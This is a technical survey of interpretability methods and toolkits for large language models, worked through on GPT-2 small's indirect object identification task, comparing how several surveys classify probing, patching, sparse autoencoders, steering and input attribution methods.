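# Interpretability methods and toolkits for large language models: assumptions, coverage and engineering maturity

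## What an interpretability method takes in and gives back

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training sets the model's weights, which run to billions in current models, so no engineer wrote the procedure that leads from input to output. Interpretability research tries to recover parts of that procedure. Some methods mark the input words that mattered most to the output. Others record the numbers the model computes internally, or alter them during a run. Researchers apply these methods with software libraries, which can work correctly even when the method doesn't support the conclusions people draw from it.

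One small test case makes the methods easier to compare. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences of one pattern, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The expected next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification. It is still in use, and *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) reran it to demonstrate a new toolkit. GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, and Wang and colleagues saw signs of more complex behaviour in the next larger GPT-2 model, so results on this prompt are more useful for illustrating the methods than for describing current models.

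### From text to logits

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, shows how a close variant of the prompt is split. Each name, with its leading space, is one token, and so is the comma. Under the same rules, the running prompt is fourteen tokens long. Designers of such tests choose single-token names because names with different numbers of tokens would shift every later position and make runs hard to compare.

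Each token selects a row from a learned table, the embedding matrix. In GPT-2 small, that row is a vector of 768 numbers, and the model adds a second vector for the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every later part of the model reads and adds to. Most current models instead handle position inside the attention step (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

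The stream passes through a stack of layers, twelve of them in GPT-2 small. A layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, which many papers call an MLP. With $x^l$ for the stream as it enters layer $l$, the update is:

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{Attn}^l(x^l)$$

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

Both updates in these equations are additions, so a block can remove what an earlier block wrote only by adding its opposite. The equations leave out a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each block reads it. The view of the stream as a shared channel comes from the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site where Anthropic researchers publish interpretability results.

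Attention is the one step that moves information between positions. Each attention block in GPT-2 small contains twelve attention heads, which makes 144 in the whole model. At position $i$ a head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for its own position and every earlier one, and the weights sum to one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the head's output as

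$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from the positions it draws on, and $W_{QK}$ determines how much weight it gives each position. On the running prompt, a head at the final "to" could put most of its weight on "Mary" and add a vector at "to" that makes "Mary" a more likely output.

The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix: $\text{FFN}(x) = g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$. The outputs of $g$ are the activations of the block's neurons. Many recent models use a gated form with a third matrix, but the block's output is still added to the residual stream.

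After the last layer, the model normalises the stream at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their total to produce probabilities. Because the final stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each head, each feed-forward block and the original embedding, plus any bias terms. Much interpretability work relies on this decomposition. It is exact only if the scale factor in the final normalisation is treated as a constant. The factor depends on the whole stream, so researchers usually freeze it at its value from the run under study.

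### The logit difference

The standard measure for the running prompt is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 generated sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name, and the difference was positive in 99.3% of them. A difference in logits equals the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other one. In the TransformerLens demo, which uses a variant of the prompt, the correct name has a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70%, while the other name has a logit of 15.35 and a probability of 4.5%.

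The subtraction isolates the model's choice between the two names. The model also has to settle whether a name, a pronoun or an article comes next, but anything that raises both names equally cancels out. With the scale factor frozen, the difference is linear in the residual stream, so every head and block has a definite share of it.

The measure ignores the rest of the vocabulary. In the demo, "the" ranks above "John", and Wang and colleagues found that the correct name received an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of roughly 80% for the same model on the same task, presumably because an answer there has to beat every token and not just the other name. Names also differ in how common they are, and a bias in the last step of GPT-2 small raises "John" by about one logit relative to "Mary" in every sentence. The demo corrects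 for this by running each sentence twice, with the names' roles exchanged, and averaging the results. A figure from the running prompt alone includes this offset.

### Hooks

All of this requires access to the model's internal numbers during a run, which a hook provides. A hook is a function that a programmer attaches to a point in the network. When the computation reaches that point, the software passes the current activation to the function. The function can store a copy, and it can also return a different array for the run to use instead.

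PyTorch, the general framework on which these libraries build, has its own hooks. TransformerLens, as described in *The Hook System*, gives every hook point a fixed name, such as `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` for the residual stream after block 5, and can remove temporary hooks automatically at the end of a run. A hook can record an activation by copying it, ablate a head (remove its contribution) by returning zeros for it, or perform activation patching by returning an activation saved from another prompt. These operations support very different conclusions, even though their code differs by only a line or two.

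### Four families on one prompt

Methods that score inputs estimate how much each token contributed to an output. For the running prompt, they return fourteen numbers. The simplest version deletes one token at a time and records the change in the output. Gradient methods instead compute how fast the output changes as the token's vector changes. Ferrando and colleagues describe a contrastive version that suits this prompt well because it takes the gradient of the logit difference, and so scores each token's influence on "Mary" relative to "John". A high score for the second "John" would show that the output is sensitive to that token, but not what the layers do with it.

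Methods that read activations turn a model's recorded internal values into something a person can interpret, without changing the run. A probe, which is a small classifier, would return its accuracy at recovering a fact from the stream at a given layer, such as which of the two names occurs twice. The logit lens applies the final projection to the stream after every layer and returns a curve of logit differences. On the eight prompts in the TransformerLens demo, the model shows no ability to do the task before layer 7. Almost all of the gain comes from the attention block in layer 9, and the curve falls after that. Two heads in layer 9 account for much of the rise, while one head in layer 10 and another in layer 11 push strongly towards the wrong name. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that a probe can detect information in a layer that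 the model may never use for its answer.

Methods that change activations rerun the model with some internal numbers altered and measure the effect. Activation patching needs a second prompt for this. If "Mary" replaces the second "John", the right answer becomes "John" and the logit difference should change sign. In the demo the average goes from 3.55 on the original prompts to −3.55 on the altered ones. The experimenter runs the altered prompt, restores one activation from the original run, and computes

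$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit difference. Zero means that the restored activation had no effect, and one means that it recovered the original answer in full. The output is a grid of such scores over layers and positions. In the early layers the demo's high scores lie at the name just before "gave", the only word that differs between the two prompts, and they shift to the final "to" around layers 7 and 8. The choice of prompts limits what the grid can show. Both prompts contain the same two names in the first clause, so the parts of the model that recognise "Mary" and "John" as names make no difference to the score. Steering belongs to this family too, and returns altered text after the user adds a chosen direction to the stream. With a refinement of patching, Wang and colleagues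 assembled a circuit of 26 heads for the task.

Methods that split activations into features rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network built for that purpose. For the running prompt, the result would be a short list of features active at each position, each with a strength and perhaps a label such as "name that has already appeared". Someone has to supply that label, and it is a further claim beyond the arithmetic.

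### Faithful and plausible explanations

According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary" by roughly this rule: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. A person asked why "Mary" is the right completion would probably say that John has the drink, people do not normally give drinks to themselves, and Mary is the only other person there. That is a good reason, but the model does not appear to use it.

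Wang and colleagues tested this with passages that mention the recipient once more. In one, John and Mary go to the store, "Mary had a good day", and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone whom the model has to name. The extra sentence doesn't affect who receives the milk, but it makes "Mary" occur twice, as "John" does. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so added length does not explain the errors. A commenter on the LessWrong post *some lessons learned from studying indirect object* described the model as cheating with a heuristic and wondered whether larger models do the same. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such passages without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what happens inside the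 model on them.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. The story about John and the drink is highly plausible and, on this evidence, unfaithful. They regard that combination as possibly the worst case, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

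Asking people to rate explanations therefore cannot establish faithfulness, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model's computation would already understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg extend the point to studies that measure whether explanations help users do a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so critics can always find a counterexample, and it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and range of inputs.

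Circuit research uses "faithful" more narrowly. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model, and their circuit retains 87% of the full model's logit difference. A smaller circuit that lacked several groups of heads scored about as well, so a close match in output is not enough to establish which circuit correctly describes the computation.

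### Working software and valid methods

It is easy to confuse four things that share a technique's name: a method, an implementation, a toolkit and an explanation. Activation patching is a method, a procedure that anyone can program. The loop in the TransformerLens demo is one implementation of it, and a separate module in the library runs the same procedure in systematic sweeps. TransformerLens as a whole is a toolkit, which combines implementations with model loading and other support code. The explanation is the grid of scores plus the user's claim about it, for example that information about the repeated name reaches the final token around layer 7.

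A method's scientific assumptions can be wrong even when the toolkit that implements it is sound. Bayat Makou and colleagues write that Murano, a toolkit that chains recording, patching, steering and other operations into one pipeline, "inherits the scientific assumptions of the methods it wraps". Their comparison of Murano with seven other systems records which operations each one documents, but they note that it does not assess the quality of the implementations.

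Software can give a wrong result even when the method is sound. Suppose a user ablates a head with a manually attached hook and forgets to remove it. In TransformerLens, such hooks persist into later runs, so the next "normal" logit difference comes from a model with that head still ablated. It is harder to notice an error when the software works but the user misinterprets its output. For example, an attention map may correctly show that a head at the final "to" puts most of its weight on the second "John". Wang and colleagues found that, for several heads with this pattern, the position of the first "John" was a more important part of the output than the name itself. A user who concluded from the map that these heads fetch the name would miss the more important part.

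The two kinds of failure need different tests. In the demo, the average logit difference recomputed from the final residual stream is 3.552, which matches the value taken directly from the model's output. This is a good check on the code, but the values would match even if a user misinterpreted the individual heads. Testing the interpretation requires an experiment on the model, such as mentioning Mary a second time in the prompt.

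## How surveys sort the methods, and what each sorting leaves out

Interpretability methods can be grouped by whether they score a model's inputs, read its activations, change those activations, or split them into features. Most surveys use other categories because they address other questions, such as whether an explanation covers one output or the whole model, or what an engineer can do with it. The choice of categories matters to anyone who looks up a method in a survey and then searches for software. For example, one survey treats sparse autoencoders as a way to decode activations, while another lists their features alongside attention heads and neurons as things that methods act on.

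### Local or global, post hoc or built in

The oldest distinctions come from explainable AI, the wider field that tries to make the decisions of any machine-learning model understandable. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, summarise them as scope and stage. A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, and a global one describes the model's overall behaviour. Interpretability is built in if the model is transparent by design, as a decision tree is, and post hoc if someone applies a method to a finished model. Post hoc methods are either model-specific or model-agnostic, and the model-agnostic ones work on a model of any structure. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka class mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal computation, as post hoc and model-specific.

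Most findings about language models fall somewhere between local and global. The fourteen token scores for the running prompt about Mary and John are clearly local, and a statement about what one attention head does on all text would be clearly global. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tags 24 methods as local, global or both. Four of the 24 are classifier probes, and the survey tags one as local, two as global and one as both. All of these tags are defensible, since a researcher trains a probe on many sentences and can then apply it to one. The survey also tags ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits by repeated patching, as local, although a circuit like the one Wang and colleagues found is a claim about every sentence of a certain pattern. Readers need to know that pattern to judge how far the result extends, and neither tag includes it.

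Palikhe and colleagues sort methods mainly by model architecture. Encoder-only models such as BERT process a whole sentence in both directions, decoder-only models such as GPT-2 predict each token from those before it, and encoder-decoder models such as T5 combine the two designs. Their summary table lists classifier probes under encoder-only and encoder-decoder models but not under decoder-only models. Yet Ferrando and colleagues, whose survey concentrates on decoder-only models, give probing its own section. The architecture labels evidently reflect where the sampled papers used a method, so a missing label doesn't mean the method can't work on that architecture.

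### By technique, by evidence and by research question

Ferrando and colleagues sort techniques by whether they localise behaviour or decode information. Localising means finding the inputs or model components responsible for a prediction, and it covers input attribution and activation patching. Decoding means working out what information the activations hold, and it covers probes, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. Token deletion and activation patching both fall under localising, and Ferrando and colleagues point out that they are directly related. Token deletion alters the input, activation patching alters activations inside the network, and both measure the change in output. Using either method therefore assumes that an altered run is informative about a normal one.

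The same arrangement groups quite different kinds of evidence together. Gradients and patching both count as localising, although a gradient estimates how an output would respond to a small change and patching measures how it did respond to a particular one. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka have a separate criterion for this difference, which they call the nature of the analysis. Observational methods examine weights, activations or gradients without altering anything, while interventional methods alter the network or its inputs. Under that definition, deleting the second "John" from the prompt is an intervention and computing a gradient for the same token is an observation, though most surveys file both under input attribution.

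Their other two criteria are the part of the network under study, from a single neuron up to a circuit, and the task, such as locating a feature or separating features that share a neuron. They call the part of the network "scope", which is also their term for the distinction between local and global, so a "scope" column in a toolkit catalogue could refer to either.

Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, start from the research question. They describe surveys like that of Ferrando and colleagues as technique-centric and offer their own as a roadmap for beginners. It has three branches:

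- Feature study asks what properties of the input a model encodes in its activations. It is targeted when the researcher already has a property in mind, and their worked case uses a probe. It is open-ended when the researcher wants to find out what is there, and their worked case uses sparse autoencoders.
- Circuit study asks which pathways through the model connect those features or components and produce a behaviour.
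- Universality asks whether a feature or circuit found in one model or task turns up in others.

This ordering makes clear that a probe can only find what its user thought to look for, which a list of techniques can easily obscure. It is also the only scheme here with a category for generalisation between models. Whether findings generalise is an open question even for indirect object identification. Sawant and Krejčí describe work on a 370-million-parameter Mamba model, which is not a transformer and solves the task differently from GPT-2 small. Nearly every part of the GPT-2 small circuit would be wrong for the Mamba model, which uses convolutions to shift names forward by one position and does the key operations in the hidden state of its 39th layer.

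Input attribution has no branch in the roadmap. Rai and colleagues say that researchers coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" partly to distinguish their work from saliency methods, which score inputs and give little or no insight into what happens inside a model. Rai and colleagues define the term broadly, to cover any work that describes a model's internals, and concede that the boundary is arguable. They call mechanistic interpretability bottom-up because it starts with small components and builds towards the behaviour of the whole. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka instead say that a "top-down approach" unites its methods, although they too describe researchers building upwards from neurons and circuits.

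The uncertain boundary affects which papers a survey finds. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database and found 960 publications for 2024 with the phrase "interpretable machine learning", but only 23 with both "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning". They treat the small figure with caution, because much of the work appeared on blogs and forums that databases do not index, and some researchers who do it have never used the name. Probing, for example, is older than the label. Searching for "mechanistic interpretability" alone also returns unrelated papers, because biologists, physicists and engineers write about mechanisms too.

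### By the unit under intervention

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, complain that most studies use ad hoc evaluations and share no theory. Their remedy comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical framework for tracing how a cause produces its effect. They treat the network as a graph of causes, with the prompt at one end and the output at the other. Anything in between through which the prompt affects the output is a mediator. The importance of a mediator $z$ is its indirect effect:

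$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2))$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $m$ is some measure of the output, $z_1$ is the mediator's normal value and $\text{do}(z = z_2)$ means that the experimenter sets the mediator to $z_2$ instead. For the running prompt, $m$ could be the logit difference and $z$ the output of one head at the final "to". If replacing that output lowered the logit difference from 3.5 to 2, the head's indirect effect would be 1.5. The replacement value $z_2$ can be the head's output on a prompt with a different answer, its average output over many prompts, or zero. Each choice gives a different number, so a reported effect is incomplete unless the experimenter states which replacement was used.

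Mueller and colleagues then sort the literature by type of mediator. A mediator can be the full output vector of a layer, the output of one block within it, an attention head, a single neuron, a group of neurons, or a direction that spans many neurons. The important difference is whether the unit already exists in the model. Researchers can list the neurons in a layer and test them one by one. They could in principle test every group too, but a vector of $n$ numbers has $2^n$ groups, which makes this impractical for the 768 numbers of GPT-2 small's residual stream. Directions that do not align with neurons are harder still to test, because finding them takes an extra trained component, such as a classifier or an autoencoder. The result then depends on how well that component was trained, as well as on the model.

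This scheme is the strictest about causal claims. Mueller and colleagues call probes and sparse autoencoders correlational because neither changes the model's computation. Either can identify a candidate direction, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it. The scheme is less informative about what a mediator means to a person. An attention head can have a large indirect effect even when nobody knows what information it carries.

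Surveys also define "neuron" differently. Mueller and colleagues use the word for any single number in a layer's output vector. Ferrando and colleagues use it only for the numbers that come out of the non-linear function in the feed-forward block. Their reason is that without such a function, one could rotate the vector and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the model's output, so no single number would have a privileged meaning. The non-linearity prevents this, which makes individual numbers more likely to mean something on their own. Two tools that both offer "neuron analysis" may therefore analyse different objects.

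The term "feature" is also used inconsistently. Rai and colleagues define it as a human-interpretable property of the input that the model encodes. Researchers who work with sparse autoencoders use it for any learned direction, including those nobody can label, which would not meet Rai and colleagues' definition.

### By use and by stage of the workflow

Zhang and colleagues wrote *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Findings of ACL, July 2026) for people who want to change a model. They object that earlier surveys blur the line between diagnosing a model and intervening in it. They list six methods for localising: magnitude analysis (looking for unusually large values), causal attribution, gradient detection, probing, vocabulary projection (the general name for methods like the logit lens) and circuit discovery. They list three for steering: amplitude manipulation, which scales or replaces activations;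 targeted optimisation, which edits or fine-tunes selected weights; and vector arithmetic, which adds a direction to the model's activations or weights.

The difference between diagnosis and intervention is the experimenter's purpose. Patching, a causal attribution method, replaces an activation, and so does amplitude manipulation, so the code for the two could be identical. Replacing an activation is localising if the experimenter does it to see what happens, and steering if they leave the replacement in place because the output is better.

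More seriously, Zhang and colleagues define localising as identifying the *causal* components responsible for a behaviour, but include probing and vocabulary projection under that heading. Neither method shows that the model uses the information the method finds, so Mueller and colleagues' classification is the safer guide here. Zhang and colleagues also treat sparse autoencoder features as one of a language model's "interpretable objects", alongside its attention heads and feed-forward blocks. These features belong to a separate network trained on the model's activations, although treating them as part of the model is convenient for anyone using an already trained autoencoder.

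*Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by the stage they examine: training, the input prompt, the computation during a run, or the generated text. The survey covers nearly 70 works on four safety problems (hallucination, harmful output and jailbreaks, bias, and leaks of private data). It divides methods for the computation stage into probing activations, perturbing components, and deciphering activations in human terms. It treats steering as a safety measure that interpretation can inform, rather than as a form of interpretation. Sorting by stage makes room for training data and the model's own explanations, which surveys of model internals rarely include, but it does not separate methods by how strong their evidence is.

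### How much access a method needs

None of these categories settles whether a given user can run a method at all. Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025), in *ICX360*, take up that question. ICX360 is an IBM toolkit that explains a model's output in terms of its prompt, and the paper refines the usual contrast between black-box and white-box methods into four levels:

- Text only. The user sees what the model writes and nothing else, which Wei and colleagues call the "truly black-box" case.
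- Output probabilities. The user also gets the logits or probabilities of the output tokens. They call this "dark-grey-box".
- Gradients. The user can compute how an output changes with the input, which requires the model's weights and a backward pass through the network. This is white-box access.
- Attention. The user can read the attention scores between output tokens and input tokens, which is white-box access too.

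Output probabilities can reveal effects that don't show up in the generated text. Suppose that deleting "the store" from the running prompt lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 1. A user with access to probabilities sees a substantial effect, but a user with only text sees the model answer "Mary" both times and may conclude that the deleted words did not matter. MExGen, one of the methods in ICX360, can use either probabilities or text. With probabilities, it measures how likely the original output remains after each change to the prompt. If only text is available, it scores how similar the new output is to the original, so its result also depends on the choice of similarity score.

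Two other methods in the toolkit each belong to a single level. CELL needs only text and searches for small edits to a prompt that change the response in a specified way, such as making it contradict the original response. Token Highlighter needs gradients and scores each prompt token by the size of the gradient at its embedding.

Wei and colleagues add two more dimensions, the size of the input units being scored and the size of the output being explained. Input units range from tokens through words, phrases and sentences to whole documents. MExGen starts with large units and refines some of them, while Token Highlighter scores tokens and can then average those scores over larger units. All three methods explain a phrase or sentence of output rather than a single token. Other surveys omit these dimensions, though a score for a paragraph is hardly comparable to a score for a token.

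The four access levels don't cover most of the methods in the later surveys. ICX360 deliberately leaves out mechanistic explanations, so its list has no entry for reading the residual stream or for changing it. A service might reasonably allow reading but forbid changes. The list also omits access to training data, which some methods need. Palikhe and colleagues use an even coarser scheme, tagging every method as needing either internal or external access.

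### Six methods in eight schemes

The table places six methods in each scheme. An asterisk marks an entry based on a survey's definitions, where the survey itself places the method less directly.

| Scheme | Gradient scores for input tokens | Probe | Logit lens | Activation patching | Sparse autoencoder | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local or global | Local | Local, global or both | Local* | Local* | Both* | Neither* |
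| Ferrando and colleagues: technique | Localising | Decoding | Decoding | Localising | Decoding | No main heading |
| Rai and colleagues: research task | Outside the field | Targeted feature study | Feature study* | Circuit study* | Open-ended feature study | An application |
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka: nature of analysis | Outside the field | Observation* | Observation* | Intervention* | Observation* | Intervention* |
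| Mueller and colleagues: causal unit | Correlational | Correlational | Correlational* | Tests a chosen unit | Correlational, proposes directions | Acts on a direction* |
| Zhang and colleagues: use | Localising | Localising | Localising | Localising | Supplies an object | Steering |
| Lee and colleagues: workflow stage | Input | Computation | Computation* | Computation* | Computation* | A safety measure |
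| Wei and colleagues: access | Gradients | Reads activations* | Reads activations* | Reads and writes activations* | Reads activations* | Writes activations* |

Surveys differ most in where they place steering. Rai and colleagues classify it as an application, Zhang and colleagues make it one of the three parts of their pipeline, and under a causal definition it is an intervention like any other. Much of the disagreement comes from whether a survey is about explanation or control, since adding a vector that makes a model more polite does not in itself explain anything. The change can be evidence for a claim about what the vector represents if the experimenter used that claim to predict it.

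Gradient scores need white-box access, as patching does, but surveys of mechanistic work differ on whether to include them. Rai and colleagues separate input scoring from mechanistic interpretability, as do Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, while Zhang and colleagues include gradient detection among their localising methods. A table of toolkits that used "white-box" and "mechanistic" as synonyms would hide this difference.

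Zhang and colleagues' scheme puts probes and patching in the same category, but almost every other row separates them. The access row is the most useful for choosing software, because it lets readers rule out tools before installing them. The distinction between observation and intervention is the most useful for deciding what a result can support. Neither row distinguishes a patch on a single prompt from a circuit tested on thousands of prompts.

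### Families beyond the main four

Three further families of methods appear in only some surveys. Unlike the main four, they draw their explanations from the model's own text, its training data or its design.

In self-explanation, a model explains its own behaviour in words. Palikhe and colleagues give the example of WT5, a version of T5 that generates a justification for its answer. They list chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, as a separate type. They describe both as "prompt-time" methods, in contrast to post hoc ones. Lee and colleagues call the family self-reasoning and say that earlier surveys underexplored it. These methods can work with text-only access to the model, which is their great practical advantage.

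This approach assumes that the model's account describes the computation that produced the answer. Nothing in the procedure guarantees this, because the model generates the account the same way it generates any other text. The account could be as plausible and as unfaithful as the story about John already having the drink. Methods listed under another heading can make the same assumption. Lee and colleagues mention methods that instruct a model to name the prompt tokens that influenced it. The output looks like input attribution because it marks certain words as important, but it is the model's self-report, and no one has measured the effect of those words.

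Sawant and Krejčí describe a borderline case, the activation oracle, which is a separate language model trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. They warn that its answers, which are again in fluent prose, can be plausible but wrong.

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues describe several approaches. The simplest compares the internal vector of each training example with that of the output and ranks examples by similarity, which finds related text but does not establish that the text had any effect. TracIn, a widely used gradient method, measures how well two gradients align:

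$$\nabla_\theta L(\text{training example}) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\text{output})$$

where $L$ is the loss, the quantity that training reduces, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The formula shows the core of the score at one point in training. If the product is positive, a small training step on the example would also have made the output more likely. According to Lee and colleagues, methods of this type still give a poor estimate of what would have happened had the example been absent.

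Influence functions address that question more directly by estimating how the weights and predictions would change if a training example counted for less. The derivation relies on strong assumptions, such as a convex loss (one with a single valley), which rarely hold for large language models. Data Shapley methods approximate the effect of adding or removing examples, singly or in groups, but they require so much computation that they have so far been limited to smaller models. All of these approaches also need the training data, which the developers of many large models do not release. A general-purpose interpretability toolkit that loads only a model's weights therefore cannot provide this kind of explanation.

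Intrinsic interpretability builds transparency into a model's architecture and computations from the start. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sorts the designs into five groups: functional transparency, concept alignment, representational decomposability, explicit modularisation and latent sparsity induction. Training can also contribute to interpretability. Sawant and Krejčí describe DecPO, which trains a model on preferences while penalising internal representations that are correlated or that mix unrelated concepts.

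Gao and colleagues contrast these designs with post hoc methods that interpret a trained model "through external approximations". The description fits a sparse autoencoder, which approximates activations with a second network. Activation patching is also post hoc, but the description fits it less well because patching runs the model itself and approximates nothing. The older post hoc category therefore covers methods that can fail in quite different ways.

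When interpretability is built into a model's design, the user needs a model of that kind rather than a library for an existing one. Lee and colleagues exclude methods that require major architectural changes because these are hard to integrate in practice. Interpretable designs still need checking. If a model has a component with labelled concepts, someone has to establish that the labels are right and that the answer depends on that component.

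### What surveys record about software

Surveys sort methods in much more detail than they describe the software that runs them. Ferrando and colleagues include an overview of useful tools. Lee and colleagues mark which of the works they survey come with tools that ease implementation or visualise tokens, activations, neurons or training-data attributions. Zhang and colleagues tag over 200 papers by localising and steering method, which helps readers find a technique but not judge whether its code is usable.

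The July 2026 review by Sawant and Krejčí looked likely to go further. It is a scoping review, which maps a field without grading the quality of each study, and it follows a published guideline for such reviews. According to its methods section, they extracted four things from their sources: the model architecture, the interpretability technique, whether an open-source implementation was available, and the scale of the models tested. Comparing toolkits requires the last two.

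Sawant and Krejčí's article doesn't publish the extracted data on code availability and model size. Its two tables cover the criteria for including papers and the variants of sparse autoencoders, and the text gives neither totals for the extracted data nor the number of papers that passed the screening. The discussion has only scattered remarks. Sawant and Krejčí recommend TransformerLens for quick experiments, occasionally mention a model's size, and observe that most detailed circuit analyses used small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks. That observation is plausible, but a reader cannot check it against the extracted data or find out which techniques are the exceptions.

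Even the complete chart would not have shown whether an "open-source implementation" was a maintained library or a folder of scripts used once for a paper, since distinguishing the two was outside the review's scope. For now, evidence about the software has to come from the toolkits' own papers, documentation and code, including tables in which developers rate their tool against competing ones.

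## Scoring the input: what attribution methods assume

Input attribution gives each token of a prompt a score for its effect on an output. Standard methods define "effect" differently, so they can rank the same tokens in opposite orders even when implemented correctly.

Suppose a classifier scores film reviews, giving higher scores to more favourable ones. It scores the three-token review "superb brilliant short". Either "superb" or "brilliant" adds 4 points, but the two together still add only 4. "Short" adds 1 point regardless of the other words. The full review scores 5 and an empty one scores 0.

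### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one token at a time, or puts filler in its place, and records how far the output falls:

$$\text{occ}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Without "superb", the review still scores 5 because "brilliant" is still there. Occlusion therefore gives "superb" an attribution of 0. "Brilliant" also gets 0, while "short" gets 1. Each value correctly measures the effect of removing that one token, but the ranking is odd because the two words of praise account for most of the total. Occlusion needs one extra model run per token and no access to the model's weights.

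### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Occlusion removes a token only from the full text, but a Shapley value averages what the token adds to every subset $S$ of the other tokens:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all tokens and $f(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. Adding "superb" raises the output by 4 when the text is empty or contains only "short", but doesn't change it when "brilliant" is already present. The weights for the empty text and for "short" are 1/3 and 1/6, so the value of "superb" is 4/3 + 4/6 = 2. "Brilliant" also gets 2 and "short" gets 1.

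*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores plus a base value add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. The proof assumes some way of representing absent features but doesn't establish which way is right.

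Computing Shapley values exactly requires running the model on every subset of tokens, which takes 16,384 runs for the fourteen-token prompt about Mary and John. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values by weighted linear regression on a sample of subsets. LIME, an older method, fits a similar regression but uses heuristic weights, so it doesn't recover Shapley values.

### Integrated gradients

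A plain gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes to a token's embedding, so it fails where such changes don't affect the output. In the invented classifier, praise has already added as much to the score as it can, so "superb" and "brilliant" both have a gradient of zero.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by starting from a baseline input $x'$, moving in a straight line to the real input $x$, and adding up the gradients along the way:

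$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In this formula $F$ is the model's output and $i$ is one number in an embedding, and a token's score is the sum over its numbers. The method has a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

To apply it to the example, let each token have a strength from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (fully present), and write the classifier as $4\min(1, x_1 + x_2) + x_3$. Along the path, all three strengths equal $\alpha$. The gradient for "superb" is 4 until $\alpha$ reaches one half and 0 after that, so the integral is 2, the same as the Shapley value.

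Integrated gradients and the Shapley calculation don't always give the same result. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients attributes the whole change in the function's value to $x_1$, while the Shapley calculation splits it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

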